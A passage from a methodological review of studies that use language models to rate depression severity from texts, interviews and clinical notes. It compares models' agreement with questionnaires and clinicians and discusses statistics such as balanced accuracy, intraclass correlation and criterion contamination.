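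Accuracy can be misleading when few people in a sample are depressed. One study in the review used emails from 4,070 cancer patients, 127 of whom had depression. The model classified 92.5% of patients correctly but identified only 13% of those with depression. Labelling every patient as not depressed would have been correct for 97% of them. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the success rates for depressed and non-depressed people. The average balanced accuracy was only 71%, although this figure comes from just 16 studies.

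To judge the risk of bias, Fisher and colleagues checked whether a study had at least 100 participants, groups that were not too unequal, and a validated measure of depression. These ratings did not predict accuracy, but the checks miss some likely sources of inflated accuracy. Fisher and colleagues took the best-performing model from each study, and the best of several results is partly luck. They also did not require a separate test sample when researchers had only prompted a large language model, reasoning that such a model has no parameters fitted to the task. But choosing the best of several prompts is also a kind of fitting.

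Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*, report an average correlation of 0.61 for 15 models from 11 studies. They left out studies that used only public datasets such as DAIC-WOZ. Their figure looks comparable to those in the table of studies, but they calculated it from sensitivity and specificity. For a model that correctly classifies 80% of depressed people and 80% of the others, the usual conversion is:

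1. The odds of a positive result are 0.80/0.20 = 4 for depressed people and 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 for the others, so the odds ratio is 4/0.25 = 16.
2. The logarithm of 16, multiplied by √3/π, gives a standardised difference d of 1.53.
3. The correlation is d / √(d² + 4), or about 0.61.

An average of 0.61 therefore means that models classify roughly four in five people correctly in each group, close to Fisher and colleagues' 80% accuracy. It gives little information about whether a model can distinguish a PHQ-9 total of 12 from one of 18.

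The two reviews differ on how much the model matters. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 for deep neural networks and 0.49 for simpler methods. In Fisher and colleagues' review, traditional classifiers and transformers (the type of network behind large language models) both averaged 81%. Comparing studies can't resolve this, because researchers who use different models also tend to use different texts and samples. When Emden and colleagues tried several methods on the same diaries, the best single language model explained 34% of the variance in Beck totals and a method based on word frequencies explained 19%. So a better model helps, though the source of the text may matter more.

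### How openly people discuss their symptoms

*DepressLLM* provides the clearest evidence that the subject of a text matters, because it tested the same model on different texts by the same people, against the same questionnaire. At a cut-off of 10, GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning had an AUC of only 0.58 when it read the joyful memories (0.50 is chance). The AUC was 0.69 with the painful memories and 0.72 with both.

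GPT-4.1 did even better on other sources, with an AUC of 0.78 for daily voice recordings about mood and stress by 265 workers, mostly from call centres, and 0.88 for the DAIC-WOZ interviews. Participants in the interviews often mention a diagnosis, trouble sleeping or being in therapy, and the model can use these remarks directly. This comparison is less controlled than the one between memories, because the participants differ and the recordings and interviews are about eight times as long as the memories.

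Depression scores based on Facebook posts and text messages may agree so poorly with self-report because someone can post every day for a month without mentioning sleep, appetite or mood.

Conversations with therapists fit this pattern less well. Clients presumably talk about their problems at length, yet the correlation of 0.45 and the accuracy of 70% are both low. Perhaps nearly everyone in therapy sounds troubled, which makes it hard to tell the more depressed clients from the less depressed. But the same should be true of Ash users, and their correlation was 0.67. Sample size may explain part of the difference, since Tieleman and colleagues had data from thousands of people and the psychotherapy study had 124. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because a study of 6,551 clients of a messaging-based therapy service, listed by Fisher and colleagues, had an AUC of only 0.67, compared with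 0.88 for Ash. That study relied on word counts and emotion labels, which probably lose much of what a large language model can use.

### Who is in the sample

As with Keller and colleagues' patients, a correlation tends to be higher when severity varies more. To see by how much, set the variance of the model's scores to 1. A share r² of it follows severity, and the remaining 1 − r² is scatter. In a new group where the standard deviation of severity is u times as large, the first part grows to r²u² while the scatter stays the same. The new correlation is therefore:

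new r = r × u / √(r²u² + 1 − r²)

This assumes that the scores follow severity in a straight line, with the same scatter at every level.

The standard deviation of PHQ-9 totals was 6.4 points among Ash users and 7.6 among the essay writers. If the essay writers' scores had varied only as much as the Ash users', GPT-4's correlation would have been about 0.64 instead of 0.70. The DAIC-WOZ participants in Galatzer-Levy and colleagues' study varied less, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points on the PHQ-8. With a standard deviation of 6.4 points, Med-PaLM 2's correlation would rise from 0.55 to about 0.62, or slightly less allowing for the PHQ-8's shorter range. The adjusted correlations are then 0.64 for GPT-4 and about 0.6 for Med-PaLM 2, compared with 0.67 for the Ash users. Most of the apparent gap between Med-PaLM 2 and the other two models could therefore come from differences in how much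 the participants' scores varied.

Differences in the spread of PHQ-9 totals are too small to explain the weaker results from social media. By the same calculation, a correlation of 0.39 would reach 0.64 only if the totals were about twice as spread out, and no PHQ-9 sample in the table comes close to twice the usual spread.

Combining two very different groups in one sample can also raise a correlation. When Emden and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the participants with a history of depression, the share of variance explained fell from 41% to 20%, and the correlation from about 0.64 to 0.45. These participants' Beck totals varied more than those of the whole sample (a standard deviation of 9.4 points against 8.0), so a narrower range of severity can't explain the drop.

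The more likely reason is that a model can raise its correlation in the full sample by distinguishing patients from healthy volunteers. The average Beck total was 12.1 for patients and 3.5 for volunteers. Using only these group averages as predictions would explain about 28% of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.53. The patients-only model was also trained on fewer than half as many diaries, which would have lowered its accuracy.

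Studies that compare patients with healthy volunteers have an even greater advantage of this kind. Fisher and colleagues list one with 40 Thai patients and 40 healthy volunteers, in which the model classified 90% correctly. Such samples contain few people with mild symptoms, who are the hardest to classify and are common in any clinic that screens everyone.

### The time between the text and the questionnaire

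If someone's depression changes between writing a text and filling in a questionnaire, the model's score will agree less with the questionnaire. Gu and colleagues' participants did both in one sitting. Emden and colleagues matched each diary with the nearest Beck total within seven days. Ash users first filled in the PHQ-9, which covers the previous two weeks, and the model scored what they wrote in the week after.

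A gap of a week or two between the text and the questionnaire probably matters little. Repeat PHQ-9 scores correlated with the first scores as strongly after two weeks (0.85) as within 48 hours (0.84). The samples differ, but if depression changed much in two weeks, the two-week correlation should be clearly lower. Longer gaps are more likely to matter. A person's Facebook posts can go back years, and memories of a joyful and a painful event may contain hardly anything about the present.

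### Training on the questionnaire

Training a model on PHQ-9 totals should raise its agreement with the PHQ-9, but the size of the gain seems to depend on the text. In *DepressLLM*, fine-tuning on the memories raised GPT-4.1's AUC from 0.72 to 0.84 for other people's memories and from 0.78 to 0.83 for the daily recordings, but only from 0.875 to 0.880 for the DAIC-WOZ interviews. When people describe their symptoms openly, a model can apparently score them about as well without training. The essays fit this pattern, since GPT-4 did as well with a prompt as the smaller model did after training on PHQ-9 totals.

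Training helps most when a text contains little about symptoms, but in those cases it is hard to know what the model has learned. Emden and colleagues sorted their diaries by topic. The writers' Beck totals averaged 12.9 for diaries mainly about distress and treatment, and 2.0 for those mainly about teaching. Of all the changes the researchers tried, removing the topic words and leaving only words such as "and" or "not" made predictions worst. A model trained on these diaries could improve its agreement with the Beck inventory by giving a low score to anyone who talks about school, including a teacher who is depressed.

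## Agreement with clinicians' ratings

Language models' depression scores agree better with clinicians' ratings than with questionnaires. Their correlations with self-report questionnaires have mostly been between 0.3 and 0.7, whereas their HAM-D and MADRS totals have mostly correlated with clinicians' totals at 0.80 to 0.88. Part of the difference arises because the model usually reads the same interview that the clinician rated, and that interview covers every symptom on the scale. Even with a correlation of 0.85, a model's total can differ from the clinician's by several points.

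### What the clinician saw, heard or read

Researchers have compared models with clinicians who had quite different evidence:

- The clinician who holds the interview can see and hear the patient. Vail and colleagues and Kebe and colleagues compared models with such interviewers. So did Kim, Son and colleagues, in *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews*. Their three psychiatrists interviewed 101 cancer patients and scored 39 symptoms and everyday difficulties from 0 to 3 while the patient talked.
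- A reviewer who listens to the recording afterwards hears the patient's voice but can't see the patient's face. Drug trials use such reviewers to check the interviewers' ratings. Fodor, Ócsai and colleagues (2026), in *The MADRS Pipeline*, took reviewers' scores for 1,602 trial interviews as their criterion.
- An expert who reads only the text has the same evidence as the model. The three psychiatrists in *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes* rated patients from 1 to 7 using hospital notes alone, much as two experts had rated Gu and colleagues' essays.

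If a model's rating differs from the interviewer's, the model may have misread the transcript, or the interviewer may have seen something the transcript doesn't record, such as tears. A difference from the rating of someone who read the same text has to come from how the two interpreted it. But agreement with a reader is weaker evidence that the rating is right about the patient. A model's rating of a note can match those of three psychiatrists even if the note's writer misjudged the patient, and nobody has yet compared the ratings of these notes with a direct examination.

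*A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic* uses a different criterion, HAM-D scores that three psychiatric nurses fixed in advance for ten imaginary patients. The nurses also wrote the patients' scripts and acted the parts. The correct scores are therefore known, but actors following a script may describe their symptoms more clearly than real patients do.

Several of the researchers have a commercial interest in the results. Vail and all four co-authors work for Deliberate Solutions, the company that developed their system. Fodor and colleagues work for Clario, a part of Thermo Fisher Scientific that funded their study and is turning the work into a product. Of Kim's eight co-authors, one co-founded Genesis Lab, one is an employee there and one is a non-executive director, though the company did not fund the study.

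### Correlation, error and absolute agreement

Suppose a clinician gives five patients HAM-D totals of 6, 10, 14, 18 and 22, and a model gives them 11, 15, 19, 23 and 27. The correlation is a perfect 1, but each of the model's scores is five points too high. The first patient is in the normal range by the clinician's score but not by the model's.

The mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between the two scores regardless of direction, is 5 points here. It would be 5 whether the model scored every patient five points too high or scored some five points too high and others five points too low, so it doesn't distinguish a consistent offset from random scatter.

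A Bland-Altman plot shows the offset between two sets of scores and how much the differences vary. For each patient, the researcher plots the model's score minus the clinician's against the average of the two. One horizontal line marks the mean difference. Two more lines, 1.96 standard deviations above and below it, mark the limits of agreement, and about 95% of the differences should fall between them if they follow a bell curve. In the example, all five points lie on a flat line at 5. If the points sloped downwards, the model would be overrating mild cases relative to severe ones.

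The intraclass correlation reduces agreement to a single number, and it comes in two versions that researchers often confuse. The consistency version, written ICC(3,1), ignores an offset. The absolute-agreement version, written ICC(2,1), counts it as error. For two raters they are approximately:

consistency = P / (P + E)

absolute agreement = P / (P + E + d²/2)

P is the variance of the patients' underlying scores, E is the variance of the random error in each rater's scores, and d is the offset. In the example, P is 40, E is 0 and d is 5, so consistency is 1 and absolute agreement is 40/52.5, or 0.76.

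Absolute agreement also depends on how much the patients differ. If the clinician's totals had been 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16, P would be only 2.5:

| Measure | Clinician's totals from 6 to 22 | Clinician's totals from 12 to 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Consistency | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute agreement | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Mean absolute error | 5 points | 5 points |

The model's error is equally large in both groups. The error in points is therefore the easiest figure to interpret for a single patient, and the gap between the two intraclass correlations suggests an offset.

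### Good ranking, unstable offsets

Vail and colleagues reported all of these measures for 204 recorded interviews. Of the patients, 121 came from eating-disorder clinics and mostly had mild depressive symptoms, and 83 came from a depression study. Five models scored the HAM-D and Hamilton's anxiety scale, the HAM-A, without the items that require watching the patient (two on the HAM-D and one on the HAM-A).

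| Scale and model | Pearson correlation | Consistency | Absolute agreement | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM-D, Claude Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 3.6 |
| HAM-D, Gemini 3 Pro | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 3.3 |
| HAM-D, Llama 4 Scout | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 4.4 |
| HAM-D, GPT OSS | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 3.2 |
| HAM-D, DeepSeek R1 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 3.4 |
| HAM-A, Gemini 3 Pro | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 2.2 |
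| HAM-A, Llama 4 Scout | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 16.6 |

In the most extreme case, Llama's anxiety scores had a respectable correlation of 0.62 with clinicians' ratings, but its totals were off by nearly 17 points on average. A study that reported only the correlation would have missed this. Most of the error must have been in one direction, since errors on individual items would otherwise have cancelled out in the total. On the HAM-D depression scale, Claude had the highest correlation, but GPT OSS had the smallest error.

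Very large errors on the HAM-D seem to have been rare. Vail and colleagues also calculated the root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large errors because it squares each one before averaging. It was 1.2 to 1.3 times the mean absolute error for these models, close to the ratio of about 1.25 expected when errors follow a bell curve. They conclude that the models are stable but poorly calibrated, meaning that the models give higher scores to more depressed people but apply a different threshold from the clinicians.

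The offsets differed between the two groups of patients, so subtracting the same amount from all of a model's scores would not correct them in both. Calculated from the published figures, Gemini's HAM-D offset was about 0.4 points among the eating-disorder patients and about 4.4 points in the depression study, where its absolute agreement fell from 0.89 to 0.65. Llama's offset shrank from about 4.7 points to 1.6. A correction worked out for Gemini among the eating-disorder patients would have left its scores about 4 points off in the depression study.

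These changes are consistent with each other if Llama scored above the clinicians in both groups and Gemini scored below them in both. All five models would then have moved down by roughly 3 to 4 points relative to the clinicians. The models and prompts stayed the same, so the most likely cause is a difference in the human ratings. The models were compared with the median of at least two raters' scores in the first group, but usually with one person's rating in the second. The patients and the order of the questions also differed, so this remains an inference. It suggests that a model's offset depends on the particular clinicians as well as the model, and that a new clinic would have to measure its own.

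Vail and colleagues added expert clinicians' rules to the prompt. Many of these rules are instructions not to count a symptom, so they tend to lower scores. They cut Llama's average error from 4.4 to 3.4 points but raised Gemini's from 3.3 to 3.8, which would also fit with Llama scoring too high and Gemini too low. DeepSeek's Pearson correlation rose from 0.80 to 0.88, while its absolute agreement stayed at 0.77. The paper's abstract gives 0.877 as the absolute agreement reached with the new rules, but in the results that figure is DeepSeek's Pearson correlation.

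In Fodor and colleagues' study, training on clinicians' scores reduced error without improving the ranking much. Interviewers followed Williams and Kobak's set questions for the MADRS in sessions of about 40 minutes. Software transcribed the recordings, and GPT-4.1 divided each transcript into sections for the ten items. The researchers trained RoBERTa, the small model that Gu and colleagues had used for essays, on the reviewers' scores for 1,100 interviews. They tested it on 251 others, with no patient in both sets. For comparison, they gave three large models a version of Kebe and colleagues' prompt without training them.

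| Model | How it was adapted | Spearman correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Trained on reviewers' scores | 0.867 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompt only | 0.851 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompt only | 0.849 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Prompt only | 0.848 | 4.1 |

The difference in correlation is negligible, but the prompted models' errors were more than a third larger. This contrast between correlation and error is sharper for individual symptoms. GPT-4.1 ranked patients better than RoBERTa on eight of the ten symptoms, yet RoBERTa had the smaller average error on all ten. For sleep, GPT-4.1's correlation was 0.79 and RoBERTa's was 0.62, but GPT-4.1's error was slightly larger. Training mainly fitted RoBERTa to the scores these reviewers tend to give.

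### From the average error to one patient

Kebe and colleagues judged their models mainly by the size of their errors. Their data came from 541 interviews with 277 psychiatric inpatients, each rated by one research assistant. Before starting, the assistants had to reach a kappa of at least 0.80 on every item in practice ratings. When the better models scored the items separately, their totals differed from the assistant's by an average of 3.6 to 4 points.

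An average error of 4 points is small for a group this varied. Judging by how many patients fell in each severity band, the totals had a standard deviation of about 13 points, so giving every patient the average score would produce an average error of about 10. If the errors follow a bell curve, an average error of 4 points corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.9.

Kebe and colleagues call an average error below 6 points clinically acceptable, a threshold taken from research on how large a change in a patient's MADRS total has to be before it matters. But if errors averaging 3.6 to 4 points follow a bell curve, about one patient in five would still get a total at least 6 points away from the assistant's. The errors were also larger for more severely depressed patients, for whom a wrong score may matter most.

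Researchers who score single items often count a prediction as correct if it is within one point of the clinician's rating. *Using a fine-tuned large language model for symptom-based depression evaluation* reports that its German model met this standard for 79% to 88% of ratings, depending on the item, but matched the clinician's rating exactly for only 35% to 49%. The average error was 0.7 to 1.0 points on items scored from 0 to 6, compared with about 1.7 for a rule that always predicts the average.

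A one-point tolerance is generous on a seven-point scale, especially when most patients don't have the symptom. In Kebe and colleagues' interviews, 82% of the ratings for reduced appetite were 0, 1 or 2. A program that gave every interview a 1 would have been within one point of all of those ratings.

The German study has the opposite problem. The researchers added 61 artificial interviews to 65 with patients to supply scores that were rare among the patients. This made high and low scores about equally common, which is unlike any clinic. The researchers also tested the model on the real and artificial interviews together. Artificial interviews written to illustrate a given score are probably easier to rate, so the model's accuracy for real patients could be lower than its combined accuracy.

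### Symptoms that models rate badly

Apparent sadness was among the hardest MADRS items for Kebe and colleagues' models. The better models were off by about 0.9 to 1.1 points, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 for appetite. The interviewers had asked patients what other people said about how they looked, but the answers evidently didn't make up for not seeing the patients. The German researchers left the item out for this reason.

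In Fodor and colleagues' trial interviews, RoBERTa's scores for apparent sadness correlated at 0.66 with those of the reviewers, who heard the patients but did not see them. The reviewers' scores for this item correlated at 0.90 with those of the interviewers, who did see the patients. Much of what an interviewer learns from a patient's appearance may therefore also be audible in the voice, which a transcript leaves out.

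Results for suicidal thoughts differ between studies. In Fodor and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1's ratings of this item had a correlation of only 0.59 with the reviewers' ratings, compared with 0.81 for RoBERTa's. Fodor and colleagues suspect that safety training makes large models cautious about the subject. But Llama 3.3 70B, with the same safety training, had an average error of 0.96 points on the item in their study and only 0.66 in Kebe and colleagues' study, where suicidal thoughts were among the easiest symptoms to rate. The difference could be due to the prompts, since only Kebe and colleagues' included worked examples, or to the different patients or raters.

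All five models in Vail and colleagues' study tended to overrate the HAM-D's insomnia and anxiety items. On the psychological anxiety item, their ratings had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.37 with the clinicians' ratings. But when four of these models rated anxious mood on the HAM-A from the same interviews, the correlations were 0.66 to 0.76. Since these models could detect anxiety in the transcripts, the low HAM-D correlations are more likely due to how the models, or the clinicians, applied that scale's scoring rules.

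Other studies also found more overrating than underrating. GPT-4o differed from the psychiatrists' average rating on 31 of the 77 clinical notes and rated 22 of them too high. Only one of these errors was as large as two points. The overrated notes often mentioned anxiety or described a patient in hospital. In Kim and colleagues' interviews, the psychiatrists found an average of 7.4 clinically significant problems per patient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found about 1.2 more, Gemini 2.5 Flash about 0.9 more and GPT-4o about 0.4 more, though the difference for GPT-4o could be due to chance.

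The opposite happened with Gu and colleagues' essays, where GPT-4 rarely gave the top score. An interviewer asks about everything, so a patient is likely to mention some worry or trouble sleeping that a clinician would consider too brief or too mild to count. Kim and colleagues' error analysis supports this explanation. A psychiatrist reviewed every case where a model and the interviewer disagreed about whether a problem was clinically significant. Among the clear errors, the most common cause for all three models was misjudging how frequent, lasting or disruptive the problem was.

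The reviewing psychiatrist considered 29% to 39% of the disagreements impossible to settle from the transcript. This suggests that a sizeable share of the apparent model error comes from what the patient left unclear. However, the psychiatrist knew which rating was the interviewer's and may have been inclined to defend it.

Kim and colleagues also asked the models to justify each score, and had three newer models grade the justifications. Claude quoted more evidence and explained its reasoning more clearly than GPT-4o, but agreed less with the psychiatrists. For all three models, scores with more thoroughly structured justifications tended to have larger errors. This may be because difficult cases need more explanation, but clinicians who check a score by reading the model's reasons can't assume that a well-organised justification means the score is accurate.

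Some errors are much easier to prevent, because ordinary software can add up the items and check that each score is in range. When ChatGPT scored the transcripts of the ten acted patients three times each, it got the total wrong in 10 of the 30 attempts, and five times it gave a 3 on items that only go up to 2. Its failure on weight loss is more worrying, since it gave all ten patients a 0 although the scripts called for different scores.

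### How a second clinician would have done

Four of the studies also report how closely a human rater agreed with the criterion or with other raters:

| Material | Statistic | Human rater | Models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial interviews | Spearman correlation | 0.96 | 0.85–0.87 | Fodor and colleagues |
| Cancer-care interviews | Intraclass correlation | 0.91 | 0.82–0.87 | Kim and colleagues |
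| Acted interviews | Intraclass correlation | 0.99 | 0.97 | *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic* |
| Clinical notes | Weighted kappa | 0.77–0.78 | 0.70–0.83 for GPT-4o, 0.50–0.68 for Llama 4 | *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes* |

In the three studies of interviews, the human rater agreed with the criterion more closely than any model did. For the clinical notes, the psychiatrists had only the text, and GPT-4o agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. GPT-4 also matched the experts who read essays. Models therefore seem to rate depression from text about as well as clinicians do, but less well than clinicians who can also use what they see and hear.

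Each of these comparisons has a weakness, and some favour the human. Fodor and colleagues acknowledge that their two sets of human ratings are not strictly independent. The nurses who rated the acted patients could not see the prepared scores, but they belonged to the group of three that wrote the scripts. This may help explain why they matched the script perfectly on 11 of the 21 items.

The acted patients' totals also ranged from 2 to 27, with a standard deviation of 9.4 points. If the standard deviation had been 5 points and ChatGPT had made the same errors, its intraclass correlation would have been about 0.91 instead of 0.97. There were only ten patients.

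Kim and colleagues calculated agreement over all 3,931 ratings, combining different patients and symptoms. Some of a model's agreement can therefore come from giving high ratings to problems that are common among people with cancer and low ratings to rare ones, even if the model does not distinguish one patient from another. The models also received the passage in which the psychiatrist had made each rating, so they did not have to find it. The figure for agreement between psychiatrists is more trustworthy because the second psychiatrist had not seen the first one's ratings, but it covers only 30 patients.

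For the clinical notes, the researchers emphasise a higher kappa of 0.85, between GPT-4o and the average of the three psychiatrists' ratings. An average is more reliable than a single rating, so this figure can't be fairly compared with the 0.77 to 0.78 between individual psychiatrists. GPT-4o agreed with the average more closely on longer notes, with a kappa of 0.92 for notes of at least 1,007 words (the median length) and 0.72 for shorter ones. It would probably agree less with clinicians who use the scale in their own way, because the three psychiatrists were co-authors and the prompt contained the same scoring guide that they had practised with.

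### Whether a model can correct clinicians

Two of the companies hope to use models to check human ratings, which is harder than agreeing with them. Vail and colleagues selected interviews where the system and the original clinician had differed most. An expert with 13 years' experience of reviewing ratings then scored the recordings without seeing the earlier scores. The differences from the expert's total scores added up to 22 points for the system and 26 for the original clinicians. Vail and colleagues suggest that the system could be used to correct human ratings. But the two sums are so close that the expert can't have consistently agreed with either. The comparison also leaves out interviews where the clinician and the system made the same mistake.

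Fodor and colleagues ran a more demanding test by training a program to find drug-trial interviews in which the interviewer had applied the MADRS rules badly. Reviewers had marked 60 of 610 interviews as faulty in this way. The program used the differences between the interviewer's item scores and a second set of scores. The researchers measured its success with the Matthews coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no classifications that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement.

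When the second set of scores came from the human reviewers, the coefficient was 0.70, and the program found an average of 24 of the 30 faulty interviews per test. With RoBERTa's scores, the coefficient fell to 0.12, and the program found 8 of the 30 and wrongly flagged about 36 sound interviews. A random selection of the same size would have included about 4 faulty interviews. With GPT-4.1's scores, the coefficient was 0.05. Ignoring differences small enough to be the model's own error did not help.

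The figure of 0.70 is high partly because the reviewers used the differences between their own scores and the interviewers' to decide which interviews were faulty. Even so, 0.12 is very low for a model whose totals correlate at 0.867 with the reviewers'. The likely reason is that the interviewers were more accurate than the model. Their totals had an absolute agreement of about 0.98 with the reviewers', which would mean an average difference of about 1.6 points if the patients' totals had a standard deviation of 10 points. RoBERTa's average error was 3 points, so its disagreements with the interviewers were usually due to errors in its own scores.

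## When the text and the criterion come from the same questions

When a model's depression scores agreed closely with a clinician's, both scores were usually based on the same interview. If a patient hid her insomnia from the interviewer, neither score included it, and the shared mistake counted as agreement. Psychologists call this problem criterion contamination.

### An old problem in psychological testing

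Suppose a company gives job applicants an aptitude test and later compares the results with supervisors' ratings. If the supervisors have seen the test results, they may rate the high scorers more generously. The test will then seem to predict good work even if it measures nothing useful.

Li, Hussain and colleagues apply this idea to language models in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*. They cite a 1941 article by Bellows on criteria for job performance and a 1965 study by Goldberg of how clinicians diagnose patients from a personality test. They also quote Garb, who wrote in 2000 that researchers who build a scoring formula from interview data can't take their criterion from the same interview, and Hunsley and Meyer, who warned in 2003 that a shared source should produce "artificially high estimates of the predictor's validity or accuracy".

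Li and colleagues call an evaluation "mirror" if the text consists of answers to questions about the same symptoms that make up the criterion. In a "non-mirror" evaluation, the text comes from somewhere else, such as a life story or a routine appointment. Non-mirror correlations have been much lower. Li and colleagues cite 0.37 between a depression scale and predictions from Facebook updates, and 0.43 between a neuroticism scale and predictions from older adults' life stories. But those studies also used different people, models and questionnaires from the mirror studies, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from contamination.

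### Two interviews with the same students

To make a fairer comparison, Li and colleagues collected both kinds of text from the same 110 people, most of them students. Participants filled in the PHQ-9 and other questionnaires on a computer. A trainee clinical psychologist then asked them 31 broad questions about their education, relationships, daily habits, health and ways of coping.

The structured depression interview followed in the same sitting. It had ten yes-or-no questions, nine about the symptoms of major depression in the past two weeks and one about whether those symptoms caused serious distress or difficulty. Each "yes" scored 1 point, for a total of 0 to 10.

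Three language models then read each transcript and judged whether it contained evidence of each of the ten items in the past two weeks. The prompt told them to answer "no" if the transcript didn't mention a symptom. The number of "yes" answers was the model's score, and the criterion was always the total from the structured interview:

| Model | Correlation, structured interview | Correlation, life history | Average error, structured interview | Average error, life history |
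|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.17 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 1.23 |

The structured interview was easy for the models to score because participants answered yes or no, sometimes with a brief explanation. Rating a MADRS interview, as Kebe and colleagues' models did, takes more judgement because each symptom has seven levels of severity.

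From the life histories, GPT-4 Turbo judged 79% of items correctly. Answering "no" every time would have been slightly more accurate, at about 82%, because the average student had only 1.83 of the ten items. Only 37% of the items GPT-4 Turbo marked as present were present according to the structured interview.

Even so, its totals ranked the students moderately well. They correlated at 0.57 with the structured interview, almost the same as the 0.58 for the students' own PHQ-9 totals. The PHQ-9 covers the same symptoms as the interview, whereas the model was given text about the students' courses, friends and habits.

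The fall from 0.90 to 0.57 overstates the effect of contamination, because the life histories also contained less information. The interviewers nearly always asked about sleep and appetite but rarely asked directly about any other symptom. A model would do worse with such a text even without contamination. To separate the two effects, researchers could ask each person the same ten questions on two days, with different interviewers. The model would score one interview, and the criterion would come from the other. The text would then cover every symptom without containing the answers that produced the criterion.

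### Agreement with a separate questionnaire

The students' PHQ-9 totals offer another test, since neither interview produced them. Against this criterion, the structured interview lost most of its advantage:

| Model | Pearson, structured interview | Pearson, life history | Spearman, structured interview | Spearman, life history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
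| Llama 3 70B | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

A short calculation shows why the correlation of 0.90 dropped so far. Suppose GPT-4 Turbo's score is a near copy of the interview score, and its remaining errors have nothing to do with the PHQ-9. Its correlation with the PHQ-9 should then be:

r(model, PHQ-9) = r(model, interview) × r(interview, PHQ-9) = 0.90 × 0.58 = 0.52

The actual figure was 0.53. The calculation gives 0.52 for GPT-4o, against an actual 0.54, and 0.51 for Llama, against an actual 0.50. Each model did about as well as a slightly inaccurate copy of the interview score would have.

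The life histories gave a different result. If GPT-4 Turbo's life-history score were related to the PHQ-9 only through the interview score, the correlation between the life-history score and the PHQ-9 would be about 0.33 (0.57 × 0.58), but it was 0.55. The life histories therefore seem to have contained information about the students' PHQ-9 answers that the yes-or-no interview missed. This may include mild symptoms, which a student can report on the PHQ-9 as occurring on "several days" but might answer "no" to when asked whether they occur nearly every day.

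These calculations are only a guide, because Li and colleagues prompted the models again for the comparison with the PHQ-9, this time supplying the questionnaire's nine items and answer options. The 0.53 and 0.55 therefore come from different scores than the 0.90 and 0.57, and the finer scale may have helped more with the life histories. The calculations also depend heavily on the assumption that the errors are unrelated. Without it, correlations of 0.90 and 0.58 would allow the third to be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.88.

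Li and colleagues conclude that the mirror advantage "collapses" against an independent measure. The Pearson correlations fit this conclusion better than the Spearman correlations, which were still 0.06 to 0.11 higher for the structured interview with all three models. Differences of this size could be due to chance in a sample of 110, but that doesn't show that the two kinds of text are equally good.

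### Past distress read as present

When GPT-4 Turbo wrongly found a symptom in a student's life history, the student was often describing distress that was over or improving. The prompt restricted the evidence to the past two weeks, but the model still counted remarks about earlier difficulties. Phrases about a "history" were typical of these errors. One student, for example, mentioned a family history of mental illness, which is not evidence of the student's own recent mood.

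The model also treated ordinary variation as a symptom. One student ate a lot on some days and only drank coffee on others, and the model counted this as a change in appetite. It did better when someone described a current problem outright. For example, one student had chronic fatigue and had to save energy to get to class.

In some apparent errors, the model had read the life history correctly, but the relevant information was missing from it. One student's life history mentioned eating healthily and not being picky, so the model found no problem with appetite. In the structured interview, the same student reported a change in appetite during the past two weeks.

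Li and colleagues reduced the errors by having the models rate their confidence and changing low-confidence "yes" answers to "no". GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with the interview score rose from 0.57 to 0.64. They did not test the rule on new people, for whom the improvement might be smaller. The rule also wouldn't correct a model that confidently mistakes an old episode for a current one.

### A second scorer or a valid measure

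Li and colleagues argue that a mirror evaluation tests reliability, with the model acting as a second scorer of the same interview. This fits Campbell and Fiske's distinction between reliability and validity. It is also consistent with how closely two humans agreed when they scored the structured interview. Their median intraclass correlation across the ten items was 0.93, close to the models' correlations of about 0.90 for the total score.

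The interview's low reliability also supports this explanation. Its ten items had a Cronbach's alpha of only 0.66. If alpha reflects the interview's true reliability and the errors are independent, even an error-free measure of depression should correlate with the interview at no more than √0.66, or 0.81. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation was 0.90, probably because the model read the same answers and reproduced their errors. The comparison is uncertain because alpha can understate the reliability of a scale with varied items, and the correlation's 95% confidence interval (0.80 to 0.93) includes 0.81.

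A model can therefore have a high mirror correlation and still measure depression poorly. Suppose depression accounted for half of the variance in interview scores, and the rest came from how openly people answered that day. The interview scores would correlate with depression at √0.5, or about 0.71. A model whose scores correlated with the interview scores at 0.90 could correlate with depression at only about 0.64 (0.90 × 0.71).

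Mirror results are still relevant to validity. If other research has shown that an interview measures depression well, a model that scores the interview accurately will usually measure depression nearly as well. The evidence for validity then comes from the research on the interview, and the mirror correlation shows how much of that validity the model's scores are likely to keep.

Tieleman and colleagues point out that an interview designed to assess depression normally comes with a rating already, so a model's estimate mostly duplicates it. They expect automatic scores to be most useful where nobody has assessed depression. Li and colleagues note that asking every diagnostic question for several disorders can take longer than having the patient fill in questionnaires.

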